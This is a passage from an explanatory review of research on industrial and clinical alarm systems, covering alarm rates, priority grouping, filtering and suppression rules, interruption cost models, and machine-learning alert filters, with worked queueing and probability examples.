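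The students responded about equally fast at 1, 2, 5 and 10 alarms per ten minutes, whichever display they used. They were significantly slower at 20, but less so when the display grouped alarms by priority. Strobhar said in Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* (2010) that performance at that rate was about 40 per cent better with grouping. The time-ordered list already showed priority by colour, so the improvement must have come from the grouping.

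Grouping probably helps at high rates because there are more alarms to search. An operator can see two alarms at once in any order, but when 20 arrived in ten minutes, the students had to look for the important ones, and grouping reduced the searching. At that rate, they responded faster to the higher-priority alarms by giving less time to the low-priority ones.

The experiment did not test any rate between 10 and 20 alarms per 10 minutes, so performance could have started to fall anywhere in that range. The 2015 journal article of the same title recommends no more than one alarm a minute, the highest tested rate that caused no measurable slowing.

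EEMUA 191 uses two scales for alarm rates, as Reising and Montgomery (2005) show in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*. An average of more than ten alarms every ten minutes is very likely to be unacceptable during steady operation, but fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset should be manageable. The students' results at ten alarms per ten minutes seemed to Strobhar to contradict EEMUA 191, but their ten-minute scenarios were more like an upset, so the results are broadly consistent with the guidance.

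### Grouping by priority: the professional study

The first experiment tested students rather than operators, and its scenarios lasted only ten minutes. The second, reported in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011), tested 25 pipeline and refinery operators in one-hour scenarios with higher alarm rates and a different mix of priorities.

| | Students | Professionals |
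|---|---|---|
| Participants | 39 | 25 |
| Length of each scenario | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Alarms per ten minutes | 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 | 15, 20, 25 and 30 |
| Mix of high, medium and low | one third each | 5%, 15% and 80% |
| High-priority alarms per ten minutes at the top rate | about 7 | 1.5 |
| Effect of grouping on response time | significantly faster at 20 alarms | faster on average, but not significantly |

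The benefit may have been smaller because the professionals had very few high-priority alarms to find. Even at 30 alarms per ten minutes, they received fewer high-priority alarms than the students did at 10. Colour alone may make one or two red lines in ten minutes easy to spot.

Another possibility is that professionals need less help. When they repeated part of the student experiment, they were no faster than the students at 10 alarms per ten minutes but about twice as fast at 20. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare the two displays with professionals who receive many high-priority alarms. A sample of 25 people could also be too small to detect a modest benefit.

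The students worked with an even mix of priorities, which Strobhar and Harvey acknowledge is a limitation. That mix is still closer to the Energy Institute's account of real plants than the recommended mix is, so grouping might help more in existing control rooms than the professional study suggests. But plants with that many high-priority alarms have probably ranked many of them too high, so grouping would bring the operator quickly to alarms that don't matter.

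The professionals took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate, 15 alarms per ten minutes, and almost 26 seconds at the highest, 30 per ten minutes. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the alarm rate, because they used only the time-ordered list at the lowest rate and only the grouped list at the highest. If grouping sped them up, the higher rate slowed them by more than that difference. Buddaraju did find a significant difference in response time between 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes.

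As the alarm rate rose, the professional operators kept responding to high-priority and medium-priority alarms in about the same time by giving less time to low-priority ones. This is good evidence that trained people can prioritize alarms by significance under pressure. In the multitasking experiments, people largely ignored instructions about priority, perhaps because they, unlike the operators, couldn't see each alarm's priority as it arrived. But the more important alarms also had a distinctive colour or position, so the study can't show whether operators would pick out a serious alarm that looked ordinary.

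According to Chemical Processing, 80 per cent of the professionals preferred grouping, although Strobhar had told Automation World about a year earlier that operators often say they prefer alarms in order of time. The operators in the experiment had used both displays, whereas other operators may favour the one they know. Preference is also an unreliable guide to performance. In the South African trial, some operators thought they had done better with a less effective method.

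A third LSU experiment suggests that the design of the grouped list matters too. Datta (2014), in *Effect of different alarm interfaces on controller response*, compared a time-ordered list, a grouped list and a revised grouped list with 31 participants at 10 and 20 alarms per ten minutes. The revised grouped list had the shortest average response times, but only about ten people used each display, so differences between participants could have affected the result.

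### How a queue builds up

At 30 alarms per ten minutes, the professionals began to fall behind. If each alarm takes 26 seconds, 30 alarms need 780 seconds of work, but ten minutes has only 600. The operator can handle about 23 alarms in that time, leaving about 7 unhandled. If the flood lasts an hour, 180 alarms arrive and about 42 remain unhandled at the end.

Priority order determines which alarms wait, but it doesn't shorten the queue. The table assumes the operator always takes the highest-priority alarm first and spends 26 seconds on each one. The last row uses the same flood with the Milford Haven share of high-priority alarms, and groups all other alarms together.

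| Mix of priorities | Alarms arriving in ten minutes | Alarms left over |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 1.5 high, 4.5 medium, 24 low | 7 low |
| Energy Institute's actual mix | 10.5 high, 12 medium, 7.5 low | 7 low |
| 87% high | 26 high, 4 others | 3 high and all 4 others |

With the recommended mix, the operator deals with every high-priority and medium-priority alarm and still has time for 17 of the 24 low-priority ones. The operator gets to almost none of the low-priority alarms with the mix in real plants. When 87 per cent of alarms are high priority, even some high-priority alarms have to wait, and the operator can't use the priorities to decide which.

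The calculation counts all 26 seconds as working time. If that average included time an alarm waited while the operator finished another, the work per alarm was shorter and the queue would be smaller. But 26 seconds may also be too short for a real plant. Reising and Montgomery cite an analysis of videos of operators in simulator training, which found that they took about 49 seconds on average to respond to an alarm during an upset. At that speed, an operator could deal with only 12 of the 30 alarms.

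The analysis also drew on research suggesting that people should be busy for no more than 80 per cent of the available time. That raises the time needed per alarm to about a minute, which allows ten alarms in ten minutes, EEMUA's limit after an upset. Strobhar and Harvey call the published limits conservative, but they also say that the experiments give the most alarms an operator could handle with nothing else to do. The LSU operators had no phone calls, paperwork or other duties.

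Real alarm floods are often much larger than the one in the example. Of the 37 operator consoles in Reising and Montgomery's survey, 24 had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms, and the companies tended to supply data from their better consoles. If 100 alarms arrive in ten minutes and each takes 26 seconds to handle, the recommended mix gives the operator just enough time for the 20 that are high or medium priority. If 35 per cent are high priority, the operator can't finish even those.

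### Grouping by equipment and time

Designers can also organise alarms by where they come from. In *Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries through alarm summary display*, Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues (2014) tested this with 24 certified operators in a simulated plant. The study was part of the same research programme as the South African trial. They compared an ordinary alarm list with the alarm tracker, a display that shows each alarm as an icon with a short description, placed by the time it occurred.

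In the version that the South African operators used, each area of the plant has its own row of alarm icons, with the newest on the right. A burst of icons in one row shows that something has gone wrong in that area, and their order shows how the problem developed. The operator selects the row to see a detailed list of only that area's alarms, looks for a pattern, and then acknowledges the alarms together.

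Laberge and colleagues found that operators who used the tracker in this way responded to more plant events and made fewer false responses than those using the ordinary list. They credit the combination of the display and the training. The new display alone may not be enough, since many operators in the South African trial went back to reading the full list. Chemical Processing reported that focusing on one area helped more with the time-based display than with the ordinary list, which suggests that the display and the focus on one area each made the other more useful.

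Sasol later installed the display in one of its control rooms for three months and let operators choose whether to use it. All the operators at one console and half of those at the other chose to. They said it helped them connect alarms with equipment and tell old problems from new ones. When the trial ended, they asked to keep it.

Laberge and colleagues did not compare the tracker with a list grouped by priority, so it isn't clear which works better in an alarm flood. A priority list shows the operator what to deal with first, while the tracker's grouping by area and time helps them work out what has happened. A display could do both by colouring the icons according to priority.

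### A simulated chemical plant in 2025

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) provide more recent evidence on what happens to the plant itself in *Managing the unexpected*. They recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering master's students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant, and analysed data from 87. One group had ordinary alarms, and a second had a system that prioritised alarms and filtered out the less critical ones. Comparing these two groups gives the clearest test of the alarm system, because the other two groups also had on-screen procedures, and one of those had an AI assistant.

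The participants faced three faults. In the first two, gas pressure in a storage tank fell and few alarms sounded. In the third, a cooling system failed and caused an alarm flood. For 18 minutes, participants had to keep the reactor from overheating until a worker in the plant could fix the cooling system.

The prioritised system made no significant difference to errors in the first two scenarios. In the flood, the group that had it made fewer errors (p = .034) and kept the reactor under control for longer (p = .002). Their outcomes were also less harmful, although that difference fell just short of significance (p = .054).

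Two of the measures are easy to misread. Amazu and colleagues write that the prioritised group had a higher "response time" in the flood scenario, where the term means how long participants lasted before the temperature rose sharply, so longer is better. They also write that the group with ordinary alarms had higher "accuracy", but they calculate accuracy as the squared difference between a participant's setting and the correct one, so a higher number would mean a larger mistake.

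The researchers made 31 comparisons between the two groups. If the alarm system had no effect, about one or two would be significant by chance. Seven were significant, five of them in the flood, so chance is unlikely to explain them all. With so many tests, the result for errors (p = .034) is weaker evidence by itself.

This fits the LSU finding that priority helps mainly when alarms arrive quickly, and extends it from response times to whether the reactor overheats. But the second group's system both ranked and filtered alarms, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from ranking. How the system changed people's behaviour is also unclear. People who used it acknowledged and silenced more alarms during the flood, which might mean they were keeping up, but the researchers suggest elsewhere that acknowledging many alarms can be a sign that someone has failed to recognise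 the critical one.

### What priority order can hide

Grouping alarms by priority makes the order of events harder to see. Suppose a pump stops at 10:02 and raises a low-priority alarm because a spare normally takes over, but this time the spare doesn't start. The flow drops at 10:03, which raises a medium-priority alarm, and the reactor begins to overheat at 10:06, which raises a high-priority alarm. A list grouped by priority puts the reactor alarm at the top and the pump alarm near the bottom, so the operator sees the most urgent effect before its cause. The times are still on the screen, but the operator has to use them to work out the order of events.

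A time-ordered list shows the sequence directly, as long as the pump alarm has not scrolled away. In 2010, the control-system suppliers ABB and Emerson were considering a compromise display that would list alarms by time at low rates and switch automatically to priority order at high rates. Automation World presented this as a way to satisfy operators' preferences without losing the benefit of grouping. But the switch would rearrange the list at the start of an upset, while the operator was trying to work out what had happened. A button for switching between the two orders would avoid this, though a busy operator might not think to use it.

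A fixed priority can also become wrong when conditions change. The pump's alarm is low priority because the plant has a spare, but it should be high priority while the spare is being repaired. Honeywell's *Synopsis*, a summary of talks at an engineering colloquium, includes the idea of letting operators or automatic logic lower the priority of an alarm that isn't relevant when it goes off. The pump's alarm needs its priority raised instead, and the control system can do that automatically only if someone has recorded in it that the spare is out of service.

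Priorities can also become outdated within minutes. The vessel's alarm is medium priority because the operator has 20 minutes before the vessel overflows. If the repair takes 5 minutes, the operator has to start within 15. If high-priority alarms keep the operator busy for 16 minutes, the vessel will overflow while its alarm is still marked medium. A display could prevent this by showing the time left or by raising the priority as the deadline approaches, but it would need a good estimate of how fast the level is rising.

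Grouping also doesn't determine the order of alarms within each group. If the newest high-priority alarm goes to the top, older ones still move down the list. In a plant where 35 per cent of alarms are high priority, this would bring back much of the problem with newest-first lists.

Several low-priority alarms can together point to a serious fault. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a compressor bearing is failing. Its temperature is slightly high, its oil pressure slightly low, and its vibration slightly above normal, and each reading triggers a low-priority alarm. If each alarm is four times as likely when the bearing is failing as when it is healthy, and the three are otherwise independent, one alarm raises the chance that the bearing is failing to only about 4 per cent. All three raise it to 39 per cent. Engineers who rank each alarm separately may be right to mark all three low,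 but the operator should treat the combination as urgent.

An operator who is falling behind may never see the combination. In the earlier queue with the recommended mix, the operator had time for 17 of the 24 low-priority alarms. If the three bearing alarms were among the 24 and the operator chose at random, the chance of reaching all three would be about one in three. The LSU professionals did not choose at random, but they gave low-priority alarms less time, and operators need time to notice that three alarms belong together.

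When engineers foresee a combination of conditions, they can add a high-priority alarm that sounds when all three occur together. For combinations they haven't foreseen, grouping alarms by equipment would help more than grouping them by priority, because the three alarms would appear side by side in the compressor's row instead of among 21 other low-priority alarms from all over the plant.

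## Filtering and suppressing alarms

Ranking alarms changes which ones the operator handles first, but the operator still receives all of them. Filtering reduces the number by using a rule to keep some alarms off the main display. Some systems only suppress these alarms, so the operator can still call them up on request, while others delete them.

### Rules for hiding alarms

The simplest rules deal with chattering alarms. Suppose the vessel's high-level alarm has a setpoint of 85 per cent, and six readings in a row are 84.8, 85.1, 84.9, 85.2, 84.7 and 85.3. The alarm starts three times. With a deadband of two points, it still starts at 85 per cent but doesn't clear until the level falls to 83, so the operator gets one alarm instead of three. The drawback is that the alarm stays on for a while after the level drops below the setpoint.

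A time delay holds the alarm back until the reading has stayed past the setpoint for a set period, such as 30 seconds. That hardly matters if the vessel will take 20 minutes to overflow, but it uses up a quarter of the time if the vessel will overflow in two minutes. A level that hovers around the setpoint may also never stay above it for 30 seconds, so the alarm would never sound.

Some patient monitors vary the delay before an alarm sounds. Sowan, Reed and Staggers (2016), in *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors in Improving the Safety*, describe Philips monitors in a Texas hospital that can take into account how far a reading is past its limit and for how long. Some alarms in the monitors' records lasted less than a second.

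Filtering rules can remove most alarms. In *Alert burden when monitoring patients’ vital signs continuously at home*, the median was 74 alerts per patient per day. Removing faulty readings reduced it to 67, and also ignoring brief or mild deviations reduced it to 5. Most of the suppressed alerts therefore came from readings that the researchers had accepted as real, and suppressing them is safe only if those deviations are harmless.

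Other rules draw on knowledge of the plant. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) reviews several of them:

- Grouping by cause: when a pump stops and the flow drops as a result, the display shows the pump alarm and hides the low-flow alarm.
- Linked setpoints: when a level passes a second, higher setpoint, the display hides the alarm for the first.
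- Plant state: low pressure may be a fault during normal running but expected during start-up, so the system hides the alarm until start-up is over.

All three rules can fail. If a pipe breaks just after the pump stops, a rule that hides the low-flow alarm whenever the pump is off will also hide the alarm for the break. A rule based on plant state also depends on accurate state data. At Milford Haven, the control system showed a shut valve as open, and a filter relying on that reading would have repeated the error.

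Shelving lets the operator choose which alarms to hide. If a faulty sensor keeps setting off an alarm, the operator can hide that alarm for a fixed time. Pausing an alarm on a patient monitor is similar. Sowan and colleagues mention monitors that let nurses pause alarms for one or two minutes, or indefinitely. An indefinite pause is riskier because the alarm won't come back if everyone forgets about it.

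A monitor can also announce only the highest-ranking active alarm in a chain of related ones, as the Philips monitors do with three chains of heart-rhythm alarms. If a monitor is already announcing a pair of early heartbeats and then detects a pause in the heartbeat, it doesn't display the pause, which ranks lower. A nurse can find the hidden alarm by clicking an arrow at the central station. Recency matters only when two equally severe alarms come from different chains, in which case the monitor announces the more recent one.

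### Weighing delay against interruption

Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, propose a rule that, unlike those above, takes account of what the operator is doing. A computer should interrupt when leaving a report until the person would look anyway is expected to do more harm than interrupting now. They developed the rule at Microsoft Research for email, but the reasoning applies to any report that might wait.

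For a report that has just arrived, the two costs are

Cost of waiting = W × Σ p(H) × L(H)

Cost of interrupting = Σ p(F) × C(F)

W is the expected time until the person would look without prompting. H is a level of seriousness the report might have, p(H) is its probability, and L(H) is the loss per minute of delay at that level. F is something the person might be doing, and C(F) is the loss from interrupting it.

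Suppose a report has a 10 per cent chance of being serious, with a loss of 10 points a minute, and a 90 per cent chance of being minor, with a loss of 0.1 points a minute. The expected loss is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.09 points a minute. If the operator will next check the alarm list in 8 minutes, the expected loss from waiting is about 8.7 points.

There is a 70 per cent chance that the operator is doing routine work, where an interruption carries a penalty of 2 points, and a 30 per cent chance that the operator is doing a delicate procedure, where the penalty is 20. The expected penalty for interrupting is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 7.4 points, so the computer should interrupt. If the operator were known to be doing the delicate procedure, the penalty would be 20 and the computer should hold the report back.

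Several reports together can justify an interruption that none would justify alone. Suppose leaving a report unsent loses 3 points, and interrupting someone to deliver it loses 7.4. No single report is then worth sending. But if one alert covering three such reports loses 8.4 points, it is worth sending, because leaving all three unsent loses 9. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding the losses this way can exaggerate the benefit when messages overlap. Alarms from a single fault would overlap a great deal.

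The rule gives no weight to brightness, and a report's age matters only if delay causes harm. It also partly solves the problem Woods described, that designers must plan interruptions months ahead without knowing what the operator will be doing. Horvitz and colleagues estimated what a computer user was doing from their calendar, typing and mouse use, and the sounds in the room.

Some alarms don't fit the assumption that every minute of delay adds the same loss. In the vessel example, waiting does no harm as long as the operator can still finish the repair before the vessel overflows, but it does a great deal of harm after that. Horvitz and colleagues acknowledge that the loss may not grow steadily. A harder problem is that the computer needs a sensible estimate of the probability that each report is serious, and a fault nobody has thought of will probably be given a low probability.

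### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission study

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission study is the most thorough test described here of whether filters help their users. The researchers recruited 12 professional operators, with about ten years' control-room experience on average, from the Loviisa nuclear power station in Finland. The operators worked in six crews of two at a full simulator in Halden, Norway, with one member running the reactor and the other the turbine.

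Each crew completed 16 trials of 30 to 45 minutes, making 96 in all. Half the trials involved fairly simple events, such as a turbine shutting down, and half involved more complex ones, such as oil getting into the compressed-air system.

The researchers compared three levels of filtering. The first removed no alarms. The second removed nuisance alarms, including momentary ones, messages that only reported equipment status, and alarms that didn't apply in the plant's current state. The third also removed redundant alarms, using the rules for linked setpoints and shared causes.

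They also tested two ways of handling the removed alarms. In one, the system suppressed them but let operators call them up. In the other, it moved them to a separate low-priority list that was always visible but made no sound. They compared three displays: on-screen tiles for about 1,400 alarms, a smaller set of tiles with an alarm list, and alarms built into plant diagrams, with a list alongside. Each crew worked with eight combinations of these features, once in a simple scenario and once in a complex one.

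To measure performance, the researchers compared the plant's state with an ideal run, and an expert checked the crew's actions against a list. They also stopped each trial three times, blanked the screens, and asked the operators about the plant's state and their workload.

Every crew detected and handled every disturbance. None of the alarm features had a significant effect on the state of the plant. The few effects on the crews' actions, workload and awareness mostly depended on how complex the scenario was or when the researchers took the measurement. The researchers were cautious about individual findings because they had run many tests and used a lenient significance threshold of p < .1.

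The operators' preferences were much clearer.

| Level of filtering | Alarms remaining | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Nuisance alarms removed | about 50% | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Nuisance and redundant alarms removed | about 25% | 10 | 2 | 0 |

Ten of the 12 also preferred suppression to the separate list. They said the list contained little of use and might distract them, or that someone might mistake it for the main one. But they did not want the system to delete alarms. After a reactor shuts down, operators use many routine alarms to check that everything has happened as it should.

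The researchers considered whether a flaw in the experiment had hidden a real benefit, but ruled out unsuitable scenarios, poor measurements and features that cancelled each other out. They attributed the result to the fact that all the alarm systems were well designed, the simulator offered plenty of other information, and skilled operators changed their methods to suit each system. Many operators said they gave up on the alarm list when it got too long and used the tiles instead. One said he switched from the alarms to the plant diagrams once he had recognised the disturbance.

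This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that filtering might help more in a control room with poorer displays. The researchers also thought that filtering might have made more difference if the alarms had not been colour-coded by priority. The study gives little reason to think that removing three quarters of the alarms does harm, but with only six crews, it could have missed a moderate benefit.

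### Whether fewer alarms means better detection

Filtering out irrelevant alarms lowers the rate at which alarms arrive and raises the share of them that matter. Stanton et al. separated these two effects in an experiment and found that only the rate affected how well people detected target alarms.

The 45 participants, who did not work in control rooms, sorted messages from a scrolling list into four kinds of target alarm and everything else. When they had time to spare, they judged whether pairs of rotated shapes matched. Each of the nine combinations of speed and share had five participants.

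Detection was worse only at the fastest speed, one message a second, and did not differ significantly between one every four seconds and one every eight. A filter would have to remove more than 80 per cent of the irrelevant messages to raise the share of targets from 2 to 10 per cent, the range tested. On this evidence, such a filter would help by slowing the pace of messages rather than by raising the share of targets.

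One message every four seconds is still 150 in ten minutes, 15 times the usual threshold for an alarm flood. But participants only had to classify each message, whereas an operator may have to find a fault and fix it. Stanton and colleagues cite a more realistic study by Hollywell and Marshall in which control-room operators were also comfortable with 15 messages a minute, as long as they had nothing else to do. With five people in each group, the classification experiment could also have missed a modest effect of the share of messages that were targets.

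Stanton and colleagues go further and argue that removing a lot of information can make performance worse. Their own results don't show this, but they cite a 1989 study by Sanquist and Fujita that compared a conventional alarm display with an advanced one that had 80 per cent fewer alarms. Operators using the advanced display took more control actions and needed longer to bring the plant under control. Stanton and colleagues interpret this as extra work by operators searching for information that the alarms would have given them, but Sanquist and Fujita thought it might reflect better diagnosis and control.

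Both interpretations are possible, because an operator who understands a fault may take more steps to correct it. But taking longer to regain control is hard to count as a success. Unlike the conventional display, the advanced one also used colours to show which alarms needed action, so the filter may not have caused the difference.

### Noticing a second fault

If a filter stops minor alarms from crowding out serious ones, it should help most when a second fault appears while the operator is busy with the first. Results on this are mixed, according to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review of earlier work.

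In a 1985 study, Baker and colleagues had seven crews of two work through simulated faults, with and without a filter that removed about half the alarms. Crews detected 81 per cent of events that came early in a scenario but only 51 per cent of those that came late, when many other alarms were active, and the filter made little difference.

Fujita had more success in the late 1980s with a system tested on nine crews of three experienced operators. It used plant state, linked setpoints and shared causes to identify which alarms needed action, then showed those in red and the rest in yellow or green. Crews were no faster at identifying the first fault, but they detected the second significantly sooner in three of four scenarios. Fujita concluded that the system reduced operators' fixation on the first fault. This is some of the best evidence that changing the alarms can help people shift their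 attention from one problem to another, but the system lowered the priority of less important alarms instead of hiding them.

Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* describes a more recent experiment in which 11 operators from a Canadian ethylene plant worked on a detailed simulator of their own process. A refrigeration compressor failed, and the operator had to isolate the plant by closing valves and shutting off pumps while the plant burned off excess gas in a flare. The operator also had to find the one valve that stayed open although the display showed it as closed.

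The unfiltered alarm system produced about 250 alarms, while a "smart" version that took the state of the plant into account produced about five. Some trials also used automation that carried out most of the shutdown, leaving the operator with about 8 actions instead of 120. Operators rated their workload, and the researchers measured how much gas went to the flare between the first alarm and when the operator found the faulty valve.

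| Change | Operator's workload | Gas burned |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 alarms instead of 250 | lower | about the same |
| Automation of most actions | lower | lower |

Removing 98 per cent of the alarms made the job feel easier but did not clearly reduce the waste. Automation made the job feel easier and also reduced the waste, probably because it took over work that had to be done however many alarms sounded. The article also reports that the two techniques together cut response time, workload and flaring by 35 to 70 per cent.

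*Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (Simonson, Keebler and colleagues, 2022), the journal version, describes a larger design, with an intermediate level of alarm management and six scenarios instead of four. Its abstract reports that alarm management significantly affected both workload and performance, but its list of main findings mentions only lower workload for smart alarms. A benefit to the plant is therefore less certain than the benefit to the operator. The operators also knew that a valve would fail, so the experiment doesn't show whether a quieter display would help them notice a fault they weren't looking for.

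### The alarm that nobody foresaw

The main objection to filters is that their designers can't foresee every fault. A rule that works in ordinary upsets may hide the most important alarm in an unusual one. The operators in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission study raised this objection, and one said he preferred the strongest filter only on the assumption that its logic was 100 per cent correct.

But operators also miss alarms when there is no filter. Suppose 200 alarms arrive in a flood, one of them warns of a serious fault, and the operator has time to read 40, chosen at random. The chance of reading the serious one is 20 per cent. If a filter removes 150 of the others, the chance rises to 80 per cent. The operator would be better off without the filter only if it hid the serious alarm in more than three quarters of such floods.

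On a quiet shift with 20 alarms, the operator can read them all, so a filter can only reduce the chance of seeing a serious one. This is a reason to filter heavily in an alarm flood and lightly at other times. The Loviisa operators similarly suggested that it might be better to see every alarm during normal running and small disturbances.

Operators don't choose alarms at random, which weakens the argument for filters. If a serious alarm has high priority, an operator will probably reach it during an alarm flood anyway. Filters help most with serious alarms that engineers have ranked too low, but those are also the alarms that engineers are most likely to have set the filter to hide.

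Suppressing alarms is safer than deleting them because operators can still look them up. That helps an operator who wants to check a diagnosis, but an operator who doesn't suspect a second fault has no reason to look. The Loviisa operators mostly stopped scrolling through lists when they got busy, so they might not have opened a list of suppressed alarms either.

Hiding expected alarms can make unexpected ones easier to notice. In 1992, Fink and colleagues reported tests with 15 licensed nuclear operators on an alarm-system simulator. One display hid the alarms that normally follow a reactor and turbine shutdown. Operators missed half as many unusual alarms with this display as with ordinary tiles. One operator objected that the timing of the normal alarms helps crews understand what is happening.

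The designers of such a filter only need to know which alarms a normal shutdown sets off, and can leave all other alarms on display. They can also add an alarm that sounds when an expected event doesn't happen, for example when a control rod doesn't go all the way in. This approach still fails if a dangerous fault sets off only the alarms expected in a normal shutdown.

Testing helps, but it can't prove that a filter is safe. The Loviisa operators did not identify any important information that the filters had removed in the 16 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of possible upsets, that result would be consistent with filters hiding something important in up to about 17 per cent of upsets (the upper 95 per cent confidence limit). The scenarios were not a random sample, because experts on the plant wrote them and could not include upsets that no expert had foreseen.

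Hospitals can test changes to alerts on real patients' records without showing the alerts to staff. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people at a Boston hospital about the pop-up alerts in its electronic records. Before a new alert goes live, the hospital usually runs it silently for a few weeks to see when it would appear. The same method could show which alarms a proposed filter would hide, but a test of a few weeks would miss many rare faults.

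The interviews also suggest that fear of missing something leads hospitals to keep too many alerts. Some staff who approve alerts said that colleagues preferred too many to too few, and the hospital seldom retired old ones. One staff member considered an alert very good if doctors accepted it 20 per cent of the time. Khan and Schnipper cite earlier research in which clinicians ignored as many as 96 per cent of alerts. Staff may therefore miss important alerts even when the hospital hides none.

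People can also hide alarms by changing setpoints. Sowan and colleagues found that the limit for one low-oxygen alarm ranged from 90 to 50 per cent across monitors in an intensive care unit. They call 50 per cent clearly unsafe, since a patient's oxygen could fall dangerously low without setting off that alarm. They found the settings in the monitors' logs, which managers could check regularly. Such checks would be useful for filters too, especially if managers judge a filter by how many alarms it removes. *Quality vs. quantity of alarm messages* warns that relying on counts encourages excessive reductions.

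### Filters that learn from data

Some newer filters use machine learning to select which alarms to show. Many are for security operations centres, where analysts watch for attacks on computer networks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes filters that pass or suppress each alert based on information such as its type, its timing and how analysts dealt with earlier alerts. Researchers usually report how accurately these filters sort alerts, which doesn't show whether analysts catch more attacks.

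Hospital research has a similar gap. In a simulation reported in *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM for multivariate healthcare*, a neural network reduced the false alarm rate by 38.4 per cent compared with ordinary setpoints, but it missed 15.4 per cent of the real events. The simulation did not include how clinicians would respond. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, a review of alarm management that includes filtering, found only limited direct evidence of better surveillance, lower workload or safer patients.

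The simulated-plant experiment by Amazu and colleagues did measure what people achieved with filtered alarms, but it was not a test of machine learning.

Learned filters may also disagree about what to hide. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations*, compared three methods and found that they prioritized largely different groups of alerts. One method learned from rewards for its past choices, and the other two looked for alerts that differed from the usual pattern. Looking for unusual alerts seems better suited to unforeseen faults, because it doesn't require earlier examples of them. But it may hide a dangerous alert that looks ordinary, and it will pass on many unusual but harmless ones.
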